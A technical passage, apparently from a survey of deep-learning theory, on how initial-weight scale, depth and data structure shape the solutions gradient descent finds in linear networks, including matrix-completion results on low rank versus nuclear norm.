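| Teacher's cosine to the spike, A | Early weights' cosine to the spike | Loss left after the early phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1% |

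A well-aligned spike therefore makes training look almost finished after one rapid drop in the loss. The later phase disappears when A = 0, A = 1 or ρ = 0, because ν is then zero. In these cases the teacher is an eigenvector of Σ, so the weights do not have to turn.

The analysis covers two layers, one output and one spike. Its timescales also assume far more training examples than input coordinates.

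### Wide layers and ordinary initial weights

With small initial weights, the learning order depends on both the teacher and the inputs. In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) analysed very wide networks with random initial weights of the size common in practice, and found that their learning order depends only on the inputs.

In each gradient step, layer j contributes the loss gradient multiplied by two matrices, one built from the layers above it and one from the layers below. When the layers are wide and random, with suitably scaled weights, both matrices are close to the identity. They remain so for some time, and all N layers then contribute the same update:

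W ← W − ηN∇ℓ(W).

This is one-layer regression with a step size N times as large. Along a principal direction with variance λ, the error after t steps is (1 − ηNλ)^t times the initial error, whatever the targets are. Hacohen and Weinshall call this the principal-component bias.

The two accounts can predict opposite orders for the same data. Suppose one teacher mode has size 3 and input variance 1, and another has size 1 and input variance 2. A network with small initial weights learns the mode of size 3 first, because its sλ is 3 and the other's is 2. In a wide network with ordinary initial weights, the error along the mode of size 1 shrinks about twice as fast as the error along the mode of size 3.

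The approximation becomes less accurate as training goes on. In linear networks with four hidden layers of width 1,024, the matrices from the layers above began to move away from the identity around when test accuracy peaked, while those from the layers below stayed close to it. Hacohen and Weinshall proved that the input variances still govern convergence, in a more complicated form, when only the matrices from the layers below stay close to the identity.

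In their experiments with five-layer linear networks, weights along high-variance directions reached their best values first and became similar across random initializations sooner. Whitening the images removed both effects. They also trained convolutional networks, which are nonlinear, and tested them on images reduced to between 1 and 1,000 principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the data and then fell, while with 100 or 1,000 it kept rising. These results suggest that the convolutional networks also relied on high-variance directions early and used the others later.

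The bias makes early stopping useful when the low-variance directions contain mostly noise. To test this, Hacohen and Weinshall amplified either the top or the bottom 1.5% of the principal components of CIFAR-10 by a factor of 10. In both linear and convolutional networks, early stopping helped more when they amplified the bottom components.

Two-layer linear networks also fitted shuffled labels more slowly than true ones, but whitening the inputs removed the difference. When training starts from small weights, however, random targets take longer to fit even with whitened inputs, as in Lampinen and Ganguli's analysis, because the speed then depends on both the input variances and the targets' modes.

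### Rescaling the inputs

When the training inputs do not span the whole input space, the minimum-norm solution depends on the units of the inputs. For the earlier training example x = (1, 2) with target 2, the solution is (0.4, 0.8). If the first coordinate is recorded in units ten times smaller, the input becomes (10, 2) and the minimum-norm solution becomes (0.192, 0.038), which is (1.92, 0.04) in the original units. Both solutions fit the example, but for the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 1.92.

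Suppose we multiply the inputs by an invertible matrix C before training. A network that computes W′ on the input Cx computes W = W′C on the original x. Small initial weights lead to the fit with the smallest sum of squares of W′ = WC^{-1}, not of W. If C multiplies a coordinate by a large number, smaller coefficients in W′ have the same effect on the output, so the solution relies on that coordinate more.

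Only the directions missing from the training inputs matter, as before, but rescaling the inputs changes which directions are perpendicular to them. If the inputs span the whole space and the network is wide enough, the fit is unique, and rescaling affects only the path gradient descent takes to reach it. When Σ is invertible, rescaling also leaves the best map for a narrow network unchanged, because that map depends on how the teacher's outputs vary.

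### Test error with a dominant direction

Input directions with high variance also take up more of the span of a random training set, so the minimum-norm solution recovers the teacher better along them. Watanabe and colleagues calculated the effect for the spiked covariance. They assumed noise-free targets and let the number of input coordinates d and the number of examples n grow together, with the ratio γ = d/n above 1. The test error, the average squared error on new inputs, then approaches

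σ²(1 − 1/γ) [1 − A²(1 − (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ/γ)²)].

The formula comes from a general result about random data, in which the fraction of the initial error that remains along a direction of variance λ is κ/(κ + λ). Here κ = σ²(γ − 1). For γ = 3 and ρ = 20, this fraction is 67% along an ordinary direction and 9% along the spike. The test error is γ/(γ − 1) times the sum, over all directions, of the squared fraction times the direction's variance times the teacher's squared component along it.

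Watanabe and colleagues report the error relative to the variance of the targets, σ²(1 + ρA²). For γ = 3, ρ = 20 and σ = 1:

| Teacher's cosine to the spike, A | Test error | Variance of the targets | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 6 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 21 | 0.01 |

The normalised error falls about sevenfold between A = 0 and A = 0.5, but the test error falls by only 16%. Most of the improvement in the normalised error comes from the larger variance of the targets. A weak spike along the teacher can increase the test error, because new inputs also vary more along the spike and magnify any error that remains there. By the formula, this happens whenever ρ is below γ(γ − 2). For γ = 3, ρ = 1 and A = 1, the test error is 0.75, compared with 0.67 without a spike, although the normalised error still falls to 0.38.

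Simulations of two-layer networks with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units matched the formula across a range of γ. Watanabe and colleagues state the formula for two layers, but it describes the minimum-norm solution, so it does not depend on depth.

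## When only part of the teacher is observed, does training favour low rank or low norm?

In regression, adding layers cannot fill in an input direction that the data lack. In matrix completion, the missing entries can differ from row to row, and a network with two or more layers uses the entries known in some rows to fill in those missing from others, so depth changes the map that training reaches. When the weights start small, that map tends to be simple, but researchers have disagreed about whether "simple" means low rank or a small nuclear norm.

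### How the missing entries move

The loss for matrix completion is half the sum of (W_ij − M_ij)² over the observed entries, so its gradient ∇ℓ(W) is zero at every missing entry. Training a one-layer model therefore never changes its missing entries. If training starts from zero, they stay at zero, which gives the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries.

With two balanced layers, the end-to-end equation sums two terms. One multiplies the gradient on the left by (WW^T)^{1/2}, which mixes its rows, and the other multiplies it on the right by (W^T W)^{1/2}, which mixes its columns. A missing entry therefore changes in response to errors at the observed entries in its column and row. *Depth Without the Magic* (2021) also notes that, from depth 2 on, ordinary gradient steps move entries that are missing from the data.

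If the teacher is the 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and its bottom-right entry is missing, a one-layer model that starts from zero fills in 0. A two-layer network with very small initial weights fills in a value close to ½, the only value that gives W rank 1.

### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explained how a network reaches this solution. They studied symmetric two-layer networks, whose end-to-end matrix W = UU^T has no negative eigenvalues. A general product of two matrices fits this form if it is treated as the off-diagonal block of a larger symmetric matrix.

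While W is tiny, the gradient hardly changes, so U follows dU/dt = QU, where Q = −∇ℓ(0). For matrix completion, Q contains the observed values and has zeros elsewhere. This equation is a continuous version of power iteration, which finds a matrix's top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. In the example, Q has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are 2.41 and −0.41. The ratio of the part of U along the top eigenvector, (0.92, 0.38), to the other part grows about 17-fold in each unit of time. If the initialization is small enough, W is almost exactly of rank 1 before it is large enough to affect the gradient.

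W then grows and adjusts within the rank-1 matrices until it reaches a stationary point. In the example this point has rows (2, 1) and (1, ½), which fit all three observed entries, so training ends there. If no rank-1 matrix fits the data, W slows near a stationary point that is a saddle of the full loss. The tiny remainder of U along the gradient's new top direction then starts to grow, and the rank rises to 2.

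Li and colleagues turned this description into an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from W = 0, with no columns in U.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of −∇ℓ(W) and its eigenvector. If the eigenvalue is not positive, stop, because W then minimises the loss among all symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues.
3. Add the eigenvector to U as a new column, multiplied by a very small number.
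4. Run gradient descent on all of U until it reaches a stationary point, then return to step 2.

Step 4 distinguishes greedy low-rank learning from rank-1 matrix pursuit, an older method that keeps every direction it has chosen and refits only their coefficients. In Li and colleagues' experiments, greedy low-rank learning recovered low-rank teachers better.

Their proof is complete for the first phase. It assumes that the largest eigenvalue of −∇ℓ(0) is positive and unique, and that the initialisation overlaps with its eigenvector. As the initialisation shrinks, the path of gradient flow, shifted in time, then converges to the algorithm's path. If the first phase stays bounded and ends at a minimiser of the loss, gradient flow ends there too. If the second eigenvalue is half the first, the bound on the distance between the two paths shrinks only as the fifth root of the initial size of W.

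For the later phases, the result also assumes that each pause occurs at a point where no nearby matrix of the same rank has lower loss, and that the path arrives there with some overlap with the next direction. Li and colleagues expect these conditions to hold for typical problems but did not prove it. In their test on a 20×20 teacher of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the algorithm more closely as the initial scale fell.

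### Three or more layers

At each phase, the deep version of the algorithm adds one path through all the layers, with a small multiple of the new eigenvector in the first and last layers and one small number in each layer between them. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the algorithm's first phase at every depth N ≥ 3 if W starts at a multiple w(0) of the identity and the largest eigenvalue of −∇ℓ(0) is at least as large in absolute value as the most negative one.

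When a rank-1 matrix fits the data, networks of depth 3 or more keep W closer to rank 1 than depth-2 networks do. Let μ_1 and μ_2 be the two largest eigenvalues of −∇ℓ(0). At depth 2, all singular values of W except the largest are of order w(0)^{1 − μ_2/μ_1}, while at depth 3 or more they are of order w(0). For w(0) = 10^-4 and μ_2 = μ_1/2, they are about 0.01 at depth 2 and 0.0001 at depth 3 or more, up to constants. The same gap appeared when the whole teacher was observed, but there it affected only the path to the solution. Here the remaining modes help determine the missing entries, so they persist in the final solution.

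The theorem also bounds the distance between gradient flow and the algorithm at a fixed time. This bound seems to favour shallow networks, since it is of order w(0)^{0.27} at depth 3 and only w(0)^{0.17} at depth 4. Li and colleagues argue that this distance is a poor measure, because the network can be ahead of or behind the algorithm and still be very close to rank 1. The order of the leftover does not improve beyond depth 3, so they expect little gain from much deeper networks. They conjecture that depth has the same advantage in later phases, but support this only with experiments.

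### Depth in completion experiments

Arora and colleagues had already found in 2019 that depth can help. They generated random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 and trained networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 on randomly chosen entries. All hidden layers had 100 units, so the architecture did not limit the rank. The step size and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 10^-3. Depths 3 and 4 reconstructed the matrix much better than depth 2 when few entries were observed, and all three depths did well when many were.

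A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but only 975 degrees of freedom at rank 5 and 1,900 at rank 10. A full-width network can easily fit the observed entries, so only the bias of training can produce a good reconstruction. Depth 4 gave almost the same results as depth 3, as the theory of Li and colleagues later predicted.

The effect also appeared in real data when Arora and colleagues trained on 10,000 ratings from MovieLens 100K, a table of 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. The network's W had a few large singular values and many small ones, and the gap between them widened from depth 1 to depth 3. *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024) also lists less overfitting as a benefit of depth in matrix completion.

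### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits a set of observed entries is NP-hard. As *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) recounts, the usual substitute is to minimise the nuclear norm, which is a convex problem. For typical low-rank matrices, its solution is the true matrix once the number of observed entries is close to the minimum possible. If training minimised the nuclear norm, this guarantee would explain why it recovers low-rank teachers.

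Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that training symmetric two-layer networks favours low nuclear norm. Their conjecture concerns networks trained to completion from scaled-down copies of any full-rank initialization. If the trained solutions converge as the scale goes to zero, and their limit fits the data, they conjectured that this limit has the smallest nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data.

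The evidence came from experiments on 50×50 matrices observed through random measurement matrices. One test used a rank-2 teacher and 300 measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix. Gradient descent recovered the teacher when run on the two factors but not when run on W itself. When the weights started at a total size of 10^-4, the nuclear norm of the result almost equalled the minimum. Another test used only 25 measurements, too few for recovery, and training still tended towards solutions with a small nuclear norm.

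Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture when the measurement matrices are symmetric and commute, meaning that A_i A_j = A_j A_i, and W starts at a multiple of the identity. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so W keeps those eigenvectors throughout training and each eigenvalue evolves as a separate number. Let s_i be the error on reading i added up over time, and G = Σ s_i A_i. The eigenvalue of W along direction k is then

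λ_k = w(0) e^{2G_k},

where G_k is the eigenvalue of G along the same direction. If λ_k ends at a positive value while w(0) goes to zero, 2G_k must grow like log(1/w(0)). If λ_k ends at zero, 2G_k grows no faster than that. Now divide 2G by log(1/w(0)). The result is a matrix C = Σ c_i A_i whose eigenvalues are, in the limit, equal to 1 in the directions that W uses and at most 1 in the others.

This matrix certifies that W has the smallest nuclear norm. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, the nuclear norm is the trace. If W′ is any other such fit, then

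tr W′ ≥ ⟨C, W′⟩ = Σ c_i b_i = ⟨C, W⟩ = tr W.

The inequality holds because no eigenvalue of C exceeds 1. The middle equalities hold because both matrices give the readings b_i, and the last equality holds because C has eigenvalue 1 wherever W is nonzero.

Arora and colleagues extended the theorem to every depth. At depth N > 2 the exponential becomes a power, λ_k^{−(1−2/N)} = w(0)^{−(1−2/N)} − (N − 2)G_k, but dividing G by the right power of w(0) still gives a matrix with the same two properties. So when the measurements commute, depth does not affect the solution that training reaches from vanishingly small weights.

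Measurement matrices rarely commute in matrix completion. In the symmetric form of the problem, the matrices for two entries in the same row or column do not commute, so the theorem covers only cases with at most one observed entry in each row and column. Without commutation, small steps along two measurement matrices can combine to move W in a third direction. A proof then has to track how the errors change during training, which was unnecessary in the argument above.

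### Recovery theorems

A second group of results proves that training recovers a low-rank teacher, whatever it minimises. These theorems assume the restricted isometry property. Measurement matrices have this property of order k, with constant δ between 0 and 1, if every matrix W of rank at most k satisfies

(1 − δ)‖W‖² ≤ Σ_i ⟨A_i, W⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of squared entries. In the words of *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025), the measurements are nearly isotropic over low-rank matrices. Only one matrix of rank r can then fit the data if k is at least 2r, because the difference between two such matrices would have rank at most 2r and readings of zero.

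For n×n matrices, A_i with independent random entries have this property with high probability once the number of readings exceeds a constant times nk log(1/δ)/δ² (*A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery*, 2022). Matrix completion never has the property if an entry is missing, because a matrix with a 1 at that position and zeros elsewhere has rank 1 but all its readings are zero.

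Li, Ma and Zhang proved the first theorem of this kind in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017). Gradient descent from a small initialization on a full-width symmetric two-layer network comes close to the teacher, with an error that depends on the initial scale and not on the number of weights. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021), proved that gradient descent recovers the teacher from small random weights in polynomially many steps. *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023) extended this result to two separate factors.

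All three theorems require a small δ. The 2023 theorem requires order 2r + 1 and δ below a constant times 1/(κ³√r), where κ is the ratio of the teacher's largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. Combined with the count for random measurements, this condition requires a number of measurements proportional to κ⁶r²n, although a rank-r matrix has only about 2rn degrees of freedom. The theorems also cover only two-layer networks. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) predicts that small initial weights favour low rank at every depth of 2 or more, and tests this by measuring how often gradient flow recovers 20×20 matrices of rank 2 from random measurements at depths 2, 3 and 4.

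The recovery theorems do not show whether training favours low rank or low norm, because when the restricted isometry property holds with a small enough constant, the low-rank teacher is also the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Separating the two hypotheses requires data for which the lowest-rank fit and the smallest-norm fit differ.

### Counterexamples

Li and colleagues built such a case from a symmetric 4×4 matrix. Its upper-right 2×2 block has rows (1, 100) and (100, ?), its lower-left block is the mirror image, and every other entry is missing. The two hypotheses give very different completions:

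| Completion | Missing entry of the block | Rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rank | 10,000 | 1 | 20,002 |
| Smallest nuclear norm | 1 | 2 | 400 |

The first phase of greedy low-rank learning ends at the rank-1 completion, which fits all the data. By the theorem for the first phase, gradient flow from vanishingly small weights converges to the same matrix. The limit exists and fits the data, but its nuclear norm is 50 times the smallest that a completion can have, so the conjecture is false.

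Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found an even simpler conflict between low rank and low norm. Their 2×2 matrix has 1 in both off-diagonal positions, 0 in the bottom-right corner, and a missing top-left entry x. Every completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. The nuclear norm, √(x² + 4), is smallest at x = 0, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as |x| grows, because its larger singular value goes to infinity and its smaller one to zero.

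A balanced network keeps the sign of its determinant during training. If the determinant starts positive, W_11 W_22 must stay larger than W_12 W_21. To fit the data, W_12 and W_21 have to approach 1 and W_22 has to approach 0, so W_11, and therefore every norm of W, grows to infinity as the loss falls to zero. W_11 is at least about 70 when the loss is 0.0001 and at least about 700 when it is 0.000001.

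Many common random initializations give a positive determinant with probability ½, and scaling them down does not change the sign. Razin and Cohen proved the result for gradient flow at every depth N ≥ 2, assuming the loss reaches zero. They proved that this assumption holds in only one case, a two-layer network with W starting at a multiple of the identity. In their experiments with gradient descent at several depths, the missing entry also grew as the loss fell, and the effect was clearly stronger at depth 3 than at depth 2.

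This example does not strictly contradict the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, because the conjecture assumes that a limit exists. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, a network with a positive determinant can fit the data at a finite x, but only if x is at least 100. Its nuclear norm is then at least about 100, while the smallest nuclear norm among all matrices that fit the data is 2, at x = 0.01.

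### Quasi-norms and rank

The nuclear norm fails to predict the solution at depth 3 and above, but each depth might have its own norm. A penalty on the squared weights of a depth-N network acts on W like a penalty on Σσ^{2/N}, a Schatten quasi-norm that favours low rank more strongly as N grows. One hypothesis is that training from small weights minimises the same quantity without any penalty.

The commuting case rules this out, because the limit there is the same at every depth. Arora and colleagues proved that for some commuting measurements the limit is not a local minimum of Σσ^p for any p between 0 and 1. The simplest example is a single measurement, which requires a 3×3 matrix to have trace 3. A network that starts at a multiple of the identity keeps all three eigenvalues equal and ends at the identity matrix, for which Σσ^p = 3. Raising one eigenvalue slightly and lowering another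 by the same amount keeps the trace but lowers the sum.

That example depends on a tie between the directions, but ties are not necessary. Take two diagonal measurement matrices, with diagonals (1, 0, 0.44) and (0, 1, 0.4), and readings 1.1 and 1. Two of the fits are diagonal matrices with these entries:

| Fit | Rank | Nuclear norm | Σσ^{2/3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.1 | 2.07 |
| (0, 0, 2.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.84 |

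The theorem for commuting measurements shows that training from a vanishingly small multiple of the identity reaches the first fit at every depth. A three-layer network therefore minimises neither Σσ^{2/3} nor the rank. Greedy low-rank learning predicts this result correctly. It starts with the first coordinate, where −∇ℓ(0) has its largest entry, 1.1. Once that coordinate has reached 1.1, only the second reading is still wrong, and the second coordinate has the steepest gradient, so the method adds that coordinate next. It does not revise its first choice, so it misses the single coordinate that would have fitted both readings.

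In the counterexamples, low rank thus describes the result of training better than low norm does. But training searches greedily, so it can miss the lowest rank. This agrees with the hardness result, because if gradient descent always found the lowest-rank fit quickly, it would solve an NP-hard problem.

In *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022) proposed an explanation based on volume instead of norm or rank. In the metric that depth induces on matrices, the regions around low-rank matrices have a large volume. From simulations and an analysis of this volume at finite and infinite depth, they suggest that training from small weights tends towards high-volume regions. This hypothesis does not yet predict where a particular run will end.

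### The pattern of observed entries

Whether training ends at low rank or at a small nuclear norm depends partly on which entries are observed. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) represents the data as a graph with one node for each row and each column and an edge for each observed entry. The data are connected if any two observed entries are linked by a chain of observed entries, each sharing a row or column with the next.

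They trained two-layer networks from very small weights on 3×3 matrices in which one more entry was known each time (a star marks a missing entry):

| Observed rows | Pattern | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ★), (3, ★, ★), (★, ★, 5) | Disconnected | Neither lowest rank nor smallest nuclear norm |
| (1, 2, ★), (3, 4, ★), (★, ★, 5) | Disconnected, each part complete | Smallest nuclear norm, but not lowest rank |
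| (1, 2, ★), (3, 4, ★), (6, ★, 5) | Connected | Lowest rank, but not smallest nuclear norm |

The same pattern held for random 4×4 matrices of rank 1 to 3, and for every possible arrangement of known entries in a 3×3 matrix. With connected data, training found a solution of the lowest rank each time.

When the observed entries are disconnected, training can end at a higher rank than the data require. For example, a 3×3 matrix with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in its corners, 5 in the centre and the other four entries missing has infinitely many rank-1 completions, but training ends at rank 2. The corners involve only the first and third rows and columns, and the centre only the second. The gradient for the weights of one group never contains errors from the other, so the network solves two separate problems.

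Each group grows along one direction in the hidden layer, determined by its initial weights. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the entry in the first row and second column ends at √5 cos θ. The solution has rank 1 only if the directions coincide, which a random start does not produce. The missing entries therefore vary from run to run, however small the initial scale is. The nuclear norm is at its minimum, 15, for every angle.

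Bai and colleagues point out that greedy low-rank learning fills the missing entries with zeros in this case, so it reaches a different solution from gradient descent. The first pause occurs when the network has learned the corners but not the centre. Nearby rank-1 matrices have a lower loss, which violates the assumption that Li and colleagues made about each pause.

For two layers, Bai and colleagues proved that training reaches a solution with the smallest nuclear norm when the data are disconnected and every part is complete, provided the limit exists and fits the data. This extends the commuting case, in which each part is a single entry. It also agrees with the result for regression. If the training inputs are coordinate vectors, the data are whole columns of M, which form one complete part, and the minimum-norm solution has the smallest nuclear norm.

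The result for connected data has weaker support. Bai and colleagues proved that training finds the lowest rank if it reaches the best fit at each rank along the way, but not that connected data guarantee this condition. In their experiments, training found the lowest rank only when the initial weights were very small. For a 4×4 matrix with one missing entry and a rank-3 completion, larger initial weights almost always led to rank 4, and the fourth singular value shrank steadily as they reduced the variance of the initial weights towards 10^-16.

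### Inexact observations

Real observations contain errors, so an exact low-rank fit usually does not exist. Razin and Cohen's theorem partly addresses this case. Their lower bound on the norm weakens gradually as the corner entry moves away from zero, so the bias does not depend on exact values.

Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied the low-rank phases, starting from an earlier theorem by Chou and colleagues. The theorem gives an interval of steps during which the effective rank of W stays close to that of the teacher's best rank-L approximation. For their two-layer run with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 and both accuracy parameters set to 0.1, the formulas guarantee a rank-2 phase from about step 336 to step 350. The actual phase lasts much longer, from roughly step 110 to step 460.

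Wang and Chou proved that such an interval survives a small perturbation of the teacher if the gaps between the eigenvalues are large enough. The perturbation shifts the start and end of the interval and adds an error to the effective rank, and they bound the shifts and the error in terms of the perturbation's size. They assume that every entry is observed and that each layer starts at the same multiple of the identity, so their result describes the path of training, not how training fills in missing entries. No comparable stability theorem exists for greedy low-rank learning on incomplete data.

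## How do the size and shape of the initial weights change the solution?

Many of the results so far hold in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. In practice, weights start at a finite size, which often differs between layers. In ordinary regression with a finite start, the solution is the minimum-norm one plus a remnant of the initial weights. In other problems, a finite start can produce a solution that uses every input coordinate instead of a sparse one.

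### Rich and lazy training

Suppose a model represents one coefficient as w = u² − v², with u and v both starting at α, so w starts at 0. Gradient flow on any loss in w keeps the product uv at α². With α = 10, u has risen only to 10.025 and v has fallen only to 9.975 when w reaches 1. With α = 0.01, u has risen to 1.00 and v has fallen to 0.0001.

Training is lazy when the weights barely move from their starting values, as they do for α = 10, and rich when they change substantially. In lazy training the tangent kernel keeps its initial value, so the network performs kernel regression with a kernel that does not depend on the targets. In rich training the kernel adapts to the task.

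The same reasoning applies at any depth. If N layers have weights of size α, a small change to one weight changes the output by about α^{N−1} times as much. To fit the data, the weights must therefore move by about 1/α^{N−1}, or 1/α^N of their size. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) credit Chizat and colleagues with proving that training becomes lazy as α grows, at any width.

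### Diagonal networks with a uniform start

Woodworth and colleagues then worked out what happens between the two extremes for a diagonal network with w_i = u_i² − v_i², where every u_i and v_i starts at α. The subtraction lets the network start at w = 0 without being at a saddle point.

Each u_i changes at a rate proportional to u_i itself, and each v_i at the opposite relative rate. Hence u_i = αe^{G_i} and v_i = αe^{−G_i}, where the vector G is a combination of training inputs. This gives w_i = 2α² sinh(2G_i), or

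arcsinh(w_i/2α²) = 2G_i.

At a minimum over all perfect fits, the gradient of the minimised function must be a combination of training inputs. The equation above is this condition for the function

Q(w) = Σ_i ∫_0^{w_i} arcsinh(z/2α²) dz.

If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it therefore reaches the perfect fit with the smallest Q. When α is large, arcsinh(z/2α²) is close to z/2α², so Q is close to Σ w_i²/4α², a multiple of the sum of squares. When α is tiny, the arcsinh is close to log(1/α²) for every coefficient of ordinary size, so Q is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values, which favours sparse solutions.

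For deeper diagonal networks with w_i = u_i^N − v_i^N, Woodworth and colleagues found a different Q with the same two limits. The table shows the solutions for the single training example x = (1, 2) with target 2:

| α^N | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | (0.387, 0.806) |
| 0.01 | (0.097, 0.952) | (0.041, 0.980) |
| 0.0001 | (0.010, 0.995) | (0.0007, 0.9997) |

At large α, both depths give the minimum-norm solution (0.4, 0.8). As α shrinks, both approach (0, 1), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, and depth changes only how quickly they approach it.

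With many coordinates, this difference in speed becomes extreme. For example, one vector of 1,000 coordinates has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and another spreads the same sum of squares evenly. The second vector's sum of absolute values is about 32 times as large. For Q to reproduce this ratio to within 10%, α must be as small as about 3 × 10^-9 at depth 2, but about 0.03 is small enough at depth 3. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this explains why experiments on two-layer matrix factorisation rarely show the small-weight limit cleanly, and why depth helped in the matrix completion experiments of Arora and colleagues.

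Whether a small α is worth using depends on the teacher. If only r of the d teacher coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are random, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values generalises well from about r log d examples, while the minimum-norm fit needs about d. According to the survey *Compressive Sensing*, minimising the sum of absolute values recovers every teacher supported on a given set of coordinates if and only if every nonzero vector orthogonal to all the inputs has a smaller absolute sum on that set than off it. For a single input x = (1, 2), the orthogonal vectors are the multiples of (2, −1), so this method recovers the teacher (0, 1) but not the equally sparse teacher (2, 0).

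A small α also slows training, because the weights start close to the saddle at zero and take longer to leave it. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend the largest α at which the solution still generalises. They also show that α must be extremely small only when the number of examples is close to the minimum needed for recovery, so a little more data allows a larger α.

The distance that the weights travel does not explain the bias of even this simple model. One-layer regression ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights, and Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that the same rule would imply for u and v. This penalty matches Q in both limits of α but not between them, and it approaches the sum of absolute values much faster than Q does as α shrinks.

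### Uneven starts across coordinates

If the coordinates start at different sizes, with coordinate i at αc_i, the lazy limit changes. At depth 2 and large α, Q becomes proportional to Σ w_i²/c_i², so the same w_i adds less to Q if coordinate i starts larger. In the small-α limit, the factors c_i drop out.

In deeper networks they persist even in that limit. Yun and colleagues analysed N-layer diagonal networks in which every layer starts at αc_i except the last, which starts at zero. They proved that gradient flow fits the data and that the penalty tends to

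Σ |w_i| / |c_i|^{N−2} as α → 0, and Σ w_i² / c_i^{2N−2} as α → ∞.

For the example x = (1, 2) with target 2, suppose that the first coordinate starts three times as large as the second:

| Depth | Solution at small α | Solution at large α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1.38, 0.31) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (1.91, 0.05) |

At depth 3, the uneven starting weights lead to a different sparse solution, however small they are. In a network of depth N, the solution uses the first coordinate if that coordinate's starting weight is more than 2^{1/(N−2)} times the second's. This factor is 2 at depth 3, 1.41 at depth 4 and 1.09 at depth 10, so although a deep diagonal network trained from tiny weights reaches a sparse solution, the coordinates it uses depend strongly on the relative sizes of those weights.

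The theorem covers every architecture that becomes diagonal after a fixed change of coordinates. In some convolutional networks these coordinates are the frequencies of the input, so the bias favours solutions that use few frequencies. The theorem also covers deep matrix sensing with commuting measurements.

### Uneven starts across layers

A second kind of unevenness arises when a coordinate's first-layer weight u and second-layer weight v start at different sizes. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, studied this in two-layer diagonal networks with w_i = u_i v_i − u′_i v′_i, where the primed weights start equal to the unprimed ones. The penalty has the same form as Q, but with the initial u_i² + v_i² replacing 2α², so the regime depends on this sum of squares rather than on the product u_i v_i alone.

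Initial weights with the same product can lead to different solutions. If u and v both start at 0.001, training on x = (1, 2) with target 2 ends at (0.001, 0.9995). If u starts at 1 and v at 10^-6, the product is still 10^-6, but training ends at (0.379, 0.811), close to the minimum-norm solution. Here u hardly moves, so the model is almost linear in v. In a simulated regression with 1,000 coordinates, five nonzero teacher coefficients and 100 examples, Azulay and colleagues also found that strongly unequal layers gave solutions close to the lazy ones even when the products were very small.

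Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the small-weight limit to deep networks that start in almost any direction, with neither the coordinates nor the layers matched. The penalty is

R(w) = Σ_i (t_i^+ w_i^+ + t_i^− w_i^−),

where w_i^+ and w_i^− are the positive and negative parts of w_i. A coefficient can thus cost more in one direction than in the other.

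The costs come from a race between coordinates. Take three layers whose weights on one coordinate start at α times a, b and c, with c the smallest in size. While the output is still negligible, the pull of the data on this coordinate is constant, and the conservation law expresses the two larger weights through the smallest. The time until the coordinate becomes large is a distance divided by a speed. The speed is the size of the input-output correlation for that coordinate. The distance towards positive values, apart from a factor 1/α, is

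t^+ = ∫_c^∞ dx / [√(x² + a² − c²) √(x² + b² − c²)],

and t^− is the same integral from −∞ to c.

For a = b = 1 and c = 0, the two distances are equal, at 1.57. For c = 0.5 they are 1.21 and 2.42, so R penalises a negative coefficient twice as much as a positive one of the same size. This can change the solution. For the input (1, −1.5) with target 1, the sparse fits are (1, 0) and (0, −0.67). The second has the smaller sum of absolute values, but R is 1.61 for the second and 1.21 for the first, so training ends at (1, 0). If a, b and c were all equal, t^− would be infinite, because a balanced coordinate can never change sign. Zhao and colleagues exclude such ties.

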